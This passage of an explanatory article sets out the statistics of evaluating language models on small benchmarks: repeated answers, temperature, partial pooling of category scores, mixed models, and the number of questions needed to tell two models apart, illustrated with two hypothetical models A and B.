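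They also found that treating all 495 answers as independent gave the typical model an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems, but twice as wide as it should be for the same 99 problems. With correct paired intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in their ranking were too close to separate.

The best number of answers also depends on cost. For a fixed budget, Zhou and colleagues derive it as

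K = √[(within-question variance / between-question variance) × (cost of a question / cost of an answer)]

On their test the ratio of the variances was 0.28, so five answers per question would be best if a new question cost about 88 times as much as an answer. If a question cost less than about 3.5 times as much as an answer, it would be better to add questions and have the model answer each one once. They still recommend two or three runs on some of the questions, because a single run isn't enough to separate the two kinds of variation.

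Repeated answers help more when comparing two models than when scoring one, because testing both models on the same questions cancels much of the variance between questions but none of the variance among a model's answers to the same question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found that this within-question variance is usually larger than the between-question variance in paired comparisons. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from within-question variance was about twice the standard error from between-question variance.

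For A and B, the variance of the difference on one question was 0.234. Under the earlier assumptions, 0.125 of that is within questions and 0.109 is between them. Averaging many answers per question would reduce the paired standard error by almost a third, from 7.0 to √(0.109/48), or 4.8 points. The standard error of A's score alone would fall by 18%. If A's lead stayed at 12.5 points, it would become statistically significant, but it might shrink when the models answered again.

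### Why a lower temperature is no cure

Lowering the temperature makes answers vary less from run to run, but it may only turn within-question variance into between-question variance, which averaging repeated answers can't remove. In Miller's example, where each reply is a single token with two possible values, a model that is right 60% of the time on a question is always right at temperature zero, and one that is right 40% of the time is always wrong. The between-question variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which triples the smallest variance an evaluator can reach.

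The same could happen to model A. If greedy decoding made six of its 12 uncertain answers always right and six always wrong, its SD across runs would be zero and its average would still be 75%. But the standard error from the choice of questions would rise from 5.1 to 6.25 points, and having the model answer again could no longer reduce it.

Changing the temperature can also change the average score. In Miller's second example, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between one third and 1. The model's accuracy is 67% with ordinary sampling and 75% at temperature zero, so the temperature-zero score, though steadier, would be a biased estimate of its accuracy with ordinary sampling. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the temperature could move a real model's accuracy by up to 15 points, and that higher temperatures tended to give better scores on their tests.

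Miller therefore advises against changing the temperature just to reduce variance. An evaluator should test the model at the temperature people will use and average several answers to each question. Repeated answers are unnecessary on multiple-choice tests where the model replies with a single token, if the software reports the probability of the correct token. The evaluator can use that probability as the score, which removes the within-question variance.

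## Can small categories borrow strength from one another?

A's 37.5% in table reading is based on eight questions, and rerunning the test adds no new ones. The other five categories provide some further evidence, because A got 33 of those 40 questions right. Its very low score on tables is therefore probably partly bad luck.

An evaluator who reports 37.5% for table reading ignores that evidence, an approach statisticians call no pooling. Predicting A's overall score of 75% for tables is complete pooling, which ignores the eight table questions. Partial pooling lies between the two, and *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends it as more stable than either, particularly when some groups have much more data than others.

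### Pooling A's six scores

Partial pooling moves each category's score towards the overall mean:

pooled score = overall mean + weight × (category score − overall mean)

weight = between-category variance / (between-category variance + sampling variance)

For A, the weight is the between-category variance estimated earlier divided by the total variance, or 0.029/0.050 ≈ 0.58. The table-reading estimate becomes 75 − 0.58 × 37.5, or about 53%.

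| Category | A's score | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|
| Fact recall | 100% | 90% |
| Definitions | 87.5% | 82% |
| Comparison | 87.5% | 82% |
| Causes | 75% | 75% |
| Arithmetic | 62.5% | 68% |
| Table reading | 37.5% | 53% |

The pooled scores still average 75%, so pooling doesn't affect A's overall lead over B.

This calculation uses the average sampling variance for all six categories. If it used each category's own variance estimate instead, fact recall would stay at an implausible 100%, because its estimated variance is zero.

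The weight rises with the number of questions. If A's categories had different sizes, a perfect score would become about 85% in a category of four questions and 97% in a category of 40. Small categories would then be less likely to come first or last by luck.

### What a weight of 0.58 means

The weight is also the reliability of A's category scores, which is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between categories. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) covers reliability, a central idea in educational testing, at length. The weight is also the correlation to expect between these six scores and A's scores on eight new questions in each category. With 40 questions per category, the reliability would be about 0.88.

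If the weight is right, pooling reduces the typical error of a category score from about 14 points to about 12. The gain is modest, but it can change a decision. A buyer who needs at least 50% in every category would reject A on its raw score for tables but might accept it on its pooled score of 53%. With an error of 12 points, there is still about a 40% chance that A's true accuracy on tables is below 50%.

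### Separate terms for model, category and question

The same idea works for comparing A with B. The mixed model in the neurology study had terms for the language model and the question. A test with categories needs two more:

log(odds of a right answer) = constant + model + category + question + model-by-category

- The model term is how good a language model is overall. The difference between A's and B's terms answers "is A better?"
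- The category term is how easy a kind of question is for both models.
- The question term is how easy one question is compared with others in its category. Including it makes the comparison a paired one.
- The model-by-category term is how much better or worse a model does in a category than its other terms predict. Adding the difference between A's and B's terms here to their overall difference answers "is A better at this kind of question?"

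The evaluator usually treats the category, question and model-by-category terms as draws from bell-shaped curves and estimates each curve's SD from the data. This produces the partial pooling. If the SD of the model-by-category terms is close to zero, A's lead in log odds is nearly the same in every category.

A rough version of this calculation pools the gaps between A and B. The six gaps have a variance of 0.0375, of which chance alone would produce about 0.030, so the weight is only about 0.2.

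| Category | A's lead (points) | Pooled lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fact recall | 25 | 15 |
| Definitions | 0 | 10 |
| Comparison | 37.5 | 18 |
| Causes | 0 | 10 |
| Arithmetic | −12.5 | 7 |
| Table reading | 25 | 15 |

Pooling the gaps between the models turns B's lead in arithmetic into a lead for A, although with a standard error of about 10 points. Pooling each model's scores separately would have left B ahead, by 71% to 68%. Pooling the gaps works better for comparing models because it keeps the benefit of pairing.

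Published mixed models often leave out the model-by-category term. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) asked several LLMs yes-or-no questions about 200 papers. Its mixed model had terms for the LLM, the question and the paper. Such a model can show whether two LLMs answer differently overall, but it assumes the difference is the same for every question.

With enough data, an evaluator can test whether the extra term is needed. In *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026), adding a model-by-domain term improved the fit by 1,609 on a chi-square scale where chance alone would give about 14, so the models' relative strengths clearly differed between domains. *DEPART* (2026) uses a similar term to measure how much models' relative performance varies across languages.

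### What HiBayES has shown

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting hierarchical Bayesian models, which apply partial pooling at several levels, such as subjects within broader domains. The software is designed to work even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, and the paper demonstrates it on three sets of results.

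The first was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES gave 95% intervals of 44% to 49% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning. Textbook 95% intervals would be almost the same, at 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%. Luettgau and colleagues say that ordinary error bars are much narrower and therefore misleading, but they compare their 95% intervals with bars of one standard error.

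They also prefer the HiBayES estimate of overall performance, which lies midway between the two domains, to the plain average. An average that weighted the domains equally would also lie midway, so the two figures differ mainly in how they weight the domains.

The second example compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks of 257 to 3,498 questions. HiBayES and ordinary t-tests found differences on the same two benchmarks. With so many questions in each benchmark, pooling had little to improve. The statistical model also had no question term, so it didn't account for both LLMs having answered the same questions.

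The third used GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten attempts at each task per model and setting. Most tasks had success rates near 0 or 100%, and a beta-binomial model, which lets each task have its own success rate, predicted the results better than a simpler model. Each task had only ten attempts per model and setting, but the whole dataset had 11,650 attempts.

None of these examples has only a few questions, and none compares the estimates with known true accuracies. They show that the software can handle complicated data, but not that it makes the scores of small categories more accurate.

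One of the paper's rules could also mislead people with small tests. Luettgau and colleagues say two LLMs perform equally well if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's. By that rule, a model with 36 right out of 48 (an interval of 61% to 85%) would count as performing equally well as one with 6 right out of 8 (40% to 93%), though the second could easily be 20 points worse.

### A test against known scores

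Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues provide better evidence for small groups in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024). They tested four small language models on large benchmarks, drew small samples of the answers 1,000 times, and compared the estimates for each topic with the model's accuracy on the whole dataset.

Their method uses the same weight formula but moves each score towards a regression's prediction instead of the overall mean. The regression uses features such as the language model's identity, its confidence and the text of the questions. The table shows the average squared error for multiple-choice questions, scaled so that the plain average of each topic's answers has an error of 1.

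| Questions per topic | Prediction alone | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 1.52 | 0.86 |

With ten questions per topic, partial pooling helped about as much as adding two questions to each topic. Using the prediction alone became worse than using the plain average as the number of questions per topic grew, because more questions can't correct a biased prediction.

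Pooling doesn't always help. On a set of text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, its squared error was 60% larger than the plain average's, though both errors were small. Fogliato and colleagues also warn that their intervals, which were about 20% narrower, are meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time only on average across topics, so an interval for one unusual topic may miss it much more than 5% of the time.

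### Why mixed models give narrower intervals

NIST fitted mixed models to answers from 22 LLMs on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual test. For generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, the simple average gave the widest intervals. Averaging several answers to each question made them narrower, and the mixed model made them narrower still. The estimated accuracies stayed similar.

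NIST also tested mixed models on simulated data, where the true accuracy is known. The models gave correct estimates when their assumptions fitted the data. Their extra precision depends on those assumptions. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of them, and that a failed check can reveal problems with a benchmark's design.

A narrower interval isn't better if it comes from a wrong assumption or a poor approximation. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a narrower interval from a mixed model than from the clustered method. It attributes the difference partly to the assumption that the items' effects come from one distribution, and partly to a fast calculation that underestimates uncertainty in small samples.

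*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of scientific papers by people and by AI. A paired test of the paper-by-paper averages gave p = 0.046 for the difference in correctness between the top-rated human reviewer and GPT-5.2, and a mixed model gave p < 0.001. The study attributes the smaller p-value to using every review comment instead of averages. But its mixed model had no reviewer-by-paper term, so it assumed the difference between the reviewers was the same for every paper. If the difference varies, the mixed model's p-value is too small, and the paired test is safer.

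### Borrowing across 56 subjects

In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (October 2026), Xie, Xu and colleagues applied partial pooling to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school, university and professional subjects. They used the answers of 4,272 language models to 13,232 questions in 56 subjects, with 91 to 1,534 questions per subject.

The models' scores in different subjects were closely related, with a median correlation of 0.92 between pairs of subjects. A model that ranks high in biology, for example, is likely to rank high in medicine, so its biology answers can improve the estimate of its medical ability.

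Xie and colleagues gave every model an ability in each subject and used this formula for each question:

log(odds of a right answer) = discrimination × ability in the subject + easiness

Discrimination measures how well a question separates strong models from weak ones. The fitting procedure adds a penalty when the models' abilities in a subject differ from their general abilities. Pooling ranges from none when the penalty is zero to complete when it is unlimited. Cross-validation chooses a penalty between these extremes by testing how well the fit with each candidate penalty predicts answers left out of the fitting.

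They first simulated 100 models on 18 subjects of 50 to 100 questions each. In every simulation, partial pooling estimated the models' abilities in each subject substantially better than no pooling. It did about as well as complete pooling when the subjects were very similar, and substantially better when they were less similar.

In the real MMLU data, models ranked in nearly the same order on most subjects as they did on general ability, but a few subjects differed. The rank correlation was above 0.99 for professional law, 0.70 for global facts and only 0.44 for college mathematics. Under complete pooling, 271 models ranked more than 1,000 places lower overall than under partial pooling.

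The real data can't show which ranking is right, because nobody knows the models' true abilities. The partial-pooling ranking shared 19 of its top 20 models with a ranking by simple average of the subject scores, so both gave much the same candidates for the best model. About 98% of the models were community-made variants, mostly of a few base models, which may make subjects look more closely related than they would be among more varied models.

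The study does little to support pooling for A and B. Its smallest subject had 11 times as many questions as A's categories, and two models are too few to estimate how abilities in different subjects are related.

### How far six categories can determine the weight

The weight of 0.58 is uncertain because it comes from only six scores. If category scores follow a bell-shaped curve, A's six scores are compatible with any weight from 0 to 0.93. Without table reading, the weight for the other five categories would be 0.10.

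The estimate also depends on the formula. The James–Stein formula, which accounts for the variance being estimated from only a few scores, gives a weight of 0.75 and an estimate of 47% for table reading.

A Bayesian method averages over many plausible values of the between-category variance instead of choosing one. But with only six categories, the result depends heavily on the prior, the assumption about that variance made before seeing the data. The table shows how A's pooled scores change with the assumed SD of its true accuracies.

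| Assumed SD between categories (points) | Weight | Fact recall | Table reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (complete pooling) | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.11 | 78% | 71% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 83% | 63% |
| 17 (estimated from A's scores) | 0.58 | 90% | 53% |
| 30 | 0.81 | 95% | 45% |
| Unlimited (no pooling) | 1 | 100% | 37.5% |

A prior that has little effect on a large test can determine the result on a small one. In the first HiBayES example, the prior for the SD between domains puts most of its weight below 0.2 in log odds, or about 4 points at 75% accuracy. That example had thousands of questions, so the data easily outweighed the prior. Applied to A's categories, the same prior would raise the estimate for table reading from 37.5% to more than 70%.

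Luettgau and colleagues reply that readers can criticize a prior that is stated, and that other statistical methods also make assumptions. They recommend simulating results from the prior before looking at the data, to check whether those results are plausible. For A, this check would reveal the problem, because almost all the simulated categories would have nearly the same accuracy.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a set of reasonable priors and reporting the range of results. This is the most honest approach for a test as small as A's. If SDs from 10 to 30 points all seem reasonable, A's pooled score for table reading ranges from 45% to 63%, before adding any error bar.

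Evaluators can also check whether pooling predicts held-out results better than separate estimates do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) did this with only five tasks. It fitted separate and partially pooled versions of its analysis and chose the partially pooled one by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each result from all the others. The check worked because the study had results from many participants. With 48 answers, it would probably not show clearly which version predicts better.

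### When a category doesn't belong

Partial pooling assumes that, before seeing the scores, the evaluator has no reason to expect a model to do better in one category than another. This is clearly wrong for a text-only model, such as the DeepSeek version that scored 0 out of 12 on images of heart rhythms.

Suppose A couldn't process images either, and the test had a seventh category of eight image questions, all of which A got wrong. Partial pooling would raise its image score from 0% to about 9%, although A can't see images. The zero would also lower A's overall mean and raise the between-category variance, so its pooled score for table reading would fall from 53% to 41%, even though its answers about tables hadn't changed.

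The simplest remedy is to leave such a category out of the pooling and report it separately. The evaluator should have a reason for excluding it that doesn't depend on the score, such as the model's lack of image input. Removing table reading just because A did badly on it would make the remaining categories look more alike than they are.

When a category differs in a known way but still belongs in the test, the evaluator can add that difference to the statistical model. Fogliato and colleagues' regression does this by predicting a separate value for each topic. The evaluator can also model the tasks as several groups instead of one bell-shaped curve. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) does this with a mixture of distributions, and its estimates from five attempts per task closely followed a reference based on 80.

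The labelled categories may also be the wrong groups to pool. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, used a program to group prompts with similar wording and pooled the results within each group. In tests of how two small models responded to adversarial prompts, this reduced prediction errors by 4% to 73% compared with methods that ignored the groups. For one type of attack, the program's groups gave better predictions than groups labelled by people.

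## How many questions are needed to tell two models apart?

Pooling makes better use of A's and B's answers, but it can't make up for too few questions. Someone planning a new test can calculate how many it needs.

The calculation uses statistical power, the probability that a test finds a significant difference when the models truly differ by a given amount. Researchers usually aim for power of at least 80%. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true gap that a test would detect with that power.

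### The sample-size formula

An observed gap between two models is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The observed gap varies from one set of questions to another, so if the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap would be too small to be significant about half the time. To reach significance 80% of the time (80% power), the true gap must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, because 80% of values in a normal distribution lie above the point 0.84 standard deviations below the mean.

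The paired standard error is √(V/n), where V is the variance of the difference between the models' scores on one question and n is the number of questions. Setting the gap equal to 2.8√(V/n) and solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / gap²

For A and B, V is 0.234. If it stays the same, the formula gives these numbers:

| True gap (points) | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 20 | 46 |
| 12.5 | 118 |
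| 10 | 184 |
| 5 | 735 |
| 3 | 2,041 |
| 1 | 18,367 |

The 48-question test can therefore detect a gap of about 20 points. If A's true lead is 12.5 points, the chance of detecting it was only 43%, or about 31% with the more conservative exact McNemar test.

By this formula, a single category of eight questions can detect a gap of about 48 points. That is optimistic, because the exact test can't reach significance with fewer than six disagreements, so the true gap would have to be about 80 points.

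Finding out whether A's lead differs between two categories takes even more questions. The variances of the two leads add, so V doubles. Detecting a 12.5-point difference between the leads takes about 236 questions in each category.

The evaluator has to estimate V before running the test, usually from earlier results. In Miller's example, V is 1/9 with no run-to-run variation, and detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions. Miller suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example where the models' accuracies are 65% and 60% and their scores have a correlation of 0.3. V is then 0.327, and detecting the 5-point gap takes 1,028 questions. Kotawala warns that counting only one model's variance before adjusting for the correlation gives 515 questions, about half the right number.

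Even large tests can be too small to tell apart models with close scores. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has 12,032 questions. Kotawala compared neighboring models in the top ten of its leaderboard and found that four of the nine gaps were too small for the test to detect with 80% power. Treating the 14 subjects as clusters raised the number to six.

A test can produce a p-value just below 5% and still be too small to detect the gap reliably. Two models differed by 0.46 points on the 10,042 questions of another benchmark, HellaSwag, with a p-value of about 0.049. Kotawala calculates that reliably detecting a gap of this size would take about twice as many questions. The same is true for any result right at the cutoff, because (2.8/1.96)² is about 2.

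### Why significant results from small tests exaggerate

On a small test, a difference is significant only if the observed gap is large. Suppose A's true lead over B is 5 points. With 48 questions, the observed lead must be at least 14 points to be significant, so every significant result in A's favour will be at least 9 points too high. The table shows the effect of test size, again with V = 0.234.

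| Questions | Power | Smallest significant gap (points) | Average significant gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 11% | 14 | 17 |
| 118 | 20% | 9 | 11 |
| 735 | 80% | 3.5 | 5.6 |

A significant result can also favour the wrong model. With 48 questions, about one in 30 significant results would favour B. The noisier the test, the more its significant results overstate the true difference. A significant result from a small, noisy test is therefore not especially impressive, though people sometimes think it is because the effect was strong enough to show through the noise.

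Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) brought this problem to the attention of language researchers in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. In their example, 65% of people prefer system B to system A. A survey of 100 people detects this preference more than 80% of the time, but a survey of 25 detects it only about 30% of the time. With 25 people, at least 18 (72%) must choose B for a significant result, so every significant result in B's favour overstates the true 65%.

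Card and colleagues also examined GLUE, a collection of language tests that was then a standard benchmark. Its smallest test, WNLI, had 147 questions and could detect only improvements of about 5.3 points or more over the best model. Researchers claimed an average improvement of 1.7 points on it. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the accuracy comparisons they collected had enough power. They recommended enlarging or retiring tests that could no longer detect typical improvements.

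Card and colleagues also advise against calculating a test's power from the gap observed in that test. The 43% power for A and B is correct only if their true gap is 12.5 points, and nobody knows whether it is. A buyer also shouldn't plan a follow-up test of 118 questions just because A led by 12.5 points in the first one, since the true gap may well be smaller. It is better to start from the smallest gap that would change the decision. If a 5-point advantage would justify A's higher price, the buyer needs about 735 questions.

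### More questions or more answers

Adding questions makes smaller gaps between models detectable, but halving the detectable gap takes four times as many questions. Experts spent two hours per question on *Classroom Final Exam*, and at that rate, checking 735 questions would take about 1,500 hours.

Collecting repeated answers is often cheaper than adding questions, and it reduces the part of V that comes from run-to-run variation. In Miller's example with 198 questions, this part is three quarters of V. Having each model answer every question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points, and unlimited answers would reduce it only to about 6.6.

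About 610 questions answered once would give the same improvement. That takes less than a third as many answers, but someone would have to write more than 400 new questions. Repeating answers is usually better when experts write the questions and each answer costs a few cents. For agents that work for hours on each task, the answers may be the main expense.

If A and B vary from run to run as much as assumed earlier, asking them about 60 questions ten times each would detect a 12.5-point gap as reliably as asking 118 questions once each.

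With enough answers, even a small gap between two models becomes statistically significant, but that doesn't make it important. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* describes two models, one with a 60% chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly and the other with a 61% chance. If each model answers every question many times and submits its most common answer, both will score close to 100%.

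### Choosing better questions

A and B disagree on a quarter of their questions, and A wins three quarters of those disagreements. If an evaluator chose questions on which they disagreed half the time, and A still won three quarters of the disagreements, the gap would be 25 points and a test would need 55 questions instead of 118. But the 25-point gap would apply only to the chosen questions, so a buyer could not use it to estimate A's lead on the work they want done.

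Researchers usually aim instead to find a small subset of a large benchmark that gives nearly the same scores. Many methods use the answers of earlier models. Anchor Points, for example, groups questions that earlier models handled similarly and keeps one from each group. *tinyBenchmarks* does the same with a statistical model of each question's difficulty and the ability it requires.

*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* tested how far apart two models must score on the full benchmark for a subset of its questions to rank them correctly 80% of the time. This is a much lower standard than 80% power, because the gap on the subset doesn't have to be statistically significant. With ten questions from MMLU, the models had to be 20 points apart for random questions and 12.5 for questions selected using *tinyBenchmarks*. With ten questions from MMLU-Pro, no method could reliably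 rank models less than 3.5 points apart.

Careful question selection helps most when the subset is tiny. Separating models about 2 points apart often took 250 questions, and at that size random selection did about as well as the other methods. Small subsets are least reliable when the models are similar, which is when a buyer most needs help. Among 32 models of the same size, 51% of the pairs differed by at most 5 points on MMLU-Pro, and no method could reliably rank models that close with 25 questions.

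More recent results also favour random selection. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared selection methods on 70 benchmarks. The table shows the average error in a model's score, in percentage points, on the 44 text benchmarks.

| Method | 2% of questions kept | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor Points | 7.7 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| *tinyBenchmarks* | 7.5 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
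| Random | 7.4 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| BestRand | 6.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

Random subsets occasionally produce much larger errors. Models tend to fail on the same questions, so a subset that happens to be easy raises all their scores. BestRand, the researchers' own method, reduces this risk by testing a few cheap models on a larger pool of questions and drawing many random subsets from that pool. It keeps the subset on which the models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool.

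For comparing two models, BestRand's advantage is probably smaller than in the table, because a paired comparison already cancels much of the error from drawing an easy subset.

Selecting tasks for agents gives mixed results too. When *cua-speedrun* chose 32 of 295 computer tasks, random selection had an average error of 6.0 points. The best method reduced this to 4.4, but one based on estimates of task difficulty and model ability raised it to 8.1. Drawing tasks at random from each difficulty level gave 5.1.

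*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 119 papers on shortening benchmarks and found no percentage of questions that is always safe to remove. A subset chosen using older models' answers may also work badly for newer, stronger models, which can fail on different questions. A set of only a few dozen questions leaves little to select from. The safest way to write new questions is to draw them at random from real work, with a set number in each category.

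### Can harder questions make up for a small sample?

Many tests of AI agents are small but very hard. Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line, has fewer than 100 tasks. An agent can't solve such a task with a lucky guess, so one success might seem more informative than a right answer to a multiple-choice question.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang considers the argument that one question can be enough, since nobody would object to a sample size of one if a model solved an important open problem. But such a success is so informative only because it is so unlikely, and a test made of such problems will usually produce only failures. If models solve the problems regularly, the problems aren't that special, and the usual statistics apply.

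The formula likewise implies that harder questions help only if they widen the gap between two models' scores by more than they increase the noise. They are useful when good models already answer nearly everything correctly, but if they are so hard that both models fail every one, the gap is zero, however different the models' abilities.

Wang points out that interviewers learn a lot from a few hard problems because they see how the candidate solves them. A typical LLM evaluation reduces hours of work to one right-or-wrong mark. Harder questions can't make up for a smaller sample unless each one provides more information, for example through credit for completed steps.

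### Stopping when the answer is clear

An evaluator who doesn't know how many questions to use could add them in batches and stop once the result is clear. But running an ordinary significance test after each batch and stopping at the first p-value below 5% produces too many false positives. With five equally spaced checks, two equally good models would appear significantly different about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

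A valid stopping rule requires stronger evidence because the evaluator checks the results repeatedly. Kotawala applied a rule that allows a check after every question, which roughly doubled the threshold for significance and left one more pair of MMLU-Pro models unresolved. Such rules save the most questions when one model is far ahead. If two models are close, the evaluator may have to use nearly the whole test.

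Another approach is to stop asking questions when the estimate is precise enough, whichever model is ahead. *Knowing When to Stop* presents optstop, software from the UK AI Security Institute that does this with a Bayesian method. By default, it stops when the 97% interval for a score is narrower than a chosen width, or when more answers barely narrow it. It stops less readily if a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because a rare success may not have appeared yet.

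The institute tested optstop in nine settings, each with about 200 questions and ten answers per question. Optstop would have reduced the number of answers needed by 57% to 97% while changing the average score by only 0.6 points. The reduction was largest for finely graded scores, since each gives more information than a right-or-wrong mark.

These results show that many of the repeated answers were unnecessary. They don't show that 200 questions are enough, because they were compared with the full run on the same questions. A test with 48 questions and one answer to each has far fewer answers that could be skipped. The intervals can also be too narrow. In a simulation with right-or-wrong scores, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

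### When a few dozen questions are enough

A few dozen questions are enough to find a large gap. With 48 questions and a V like that of A and B, a true gap of 20 points or more will usually be significant. Gaps of that size are common when one model is much older or smaller, or lacks an ability that the test requires.

Small tests are also useful for choosing which models to test further, because the better model only has to score higher, and its lead doesn't have to be statistically significant. If A's true lead is 12.5 points, it will lead on about 96% of 48-question tests, and if its true lead is 5 points, on about 76%. A buyer with ten candidates could use such a test to drop the weakest, then compare the two or three best on several hundred questions. The second test should use new questions, because the leaders' scores on the first were probably due in part to luck.

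The number of questions matters much less when only performance on those exact questions is of interest. Wang gives the example of a driving test whose questions are published in advance. A company might also need a model to fill in the same 48 forms every month. The only uncertainty then is how much scores vary between runs. Under the earlier assumption about A and B, the smallest detectable gap on a fixed list of 48 questions is about 14 points with one run and about 4.5 points with the average of ten runs.
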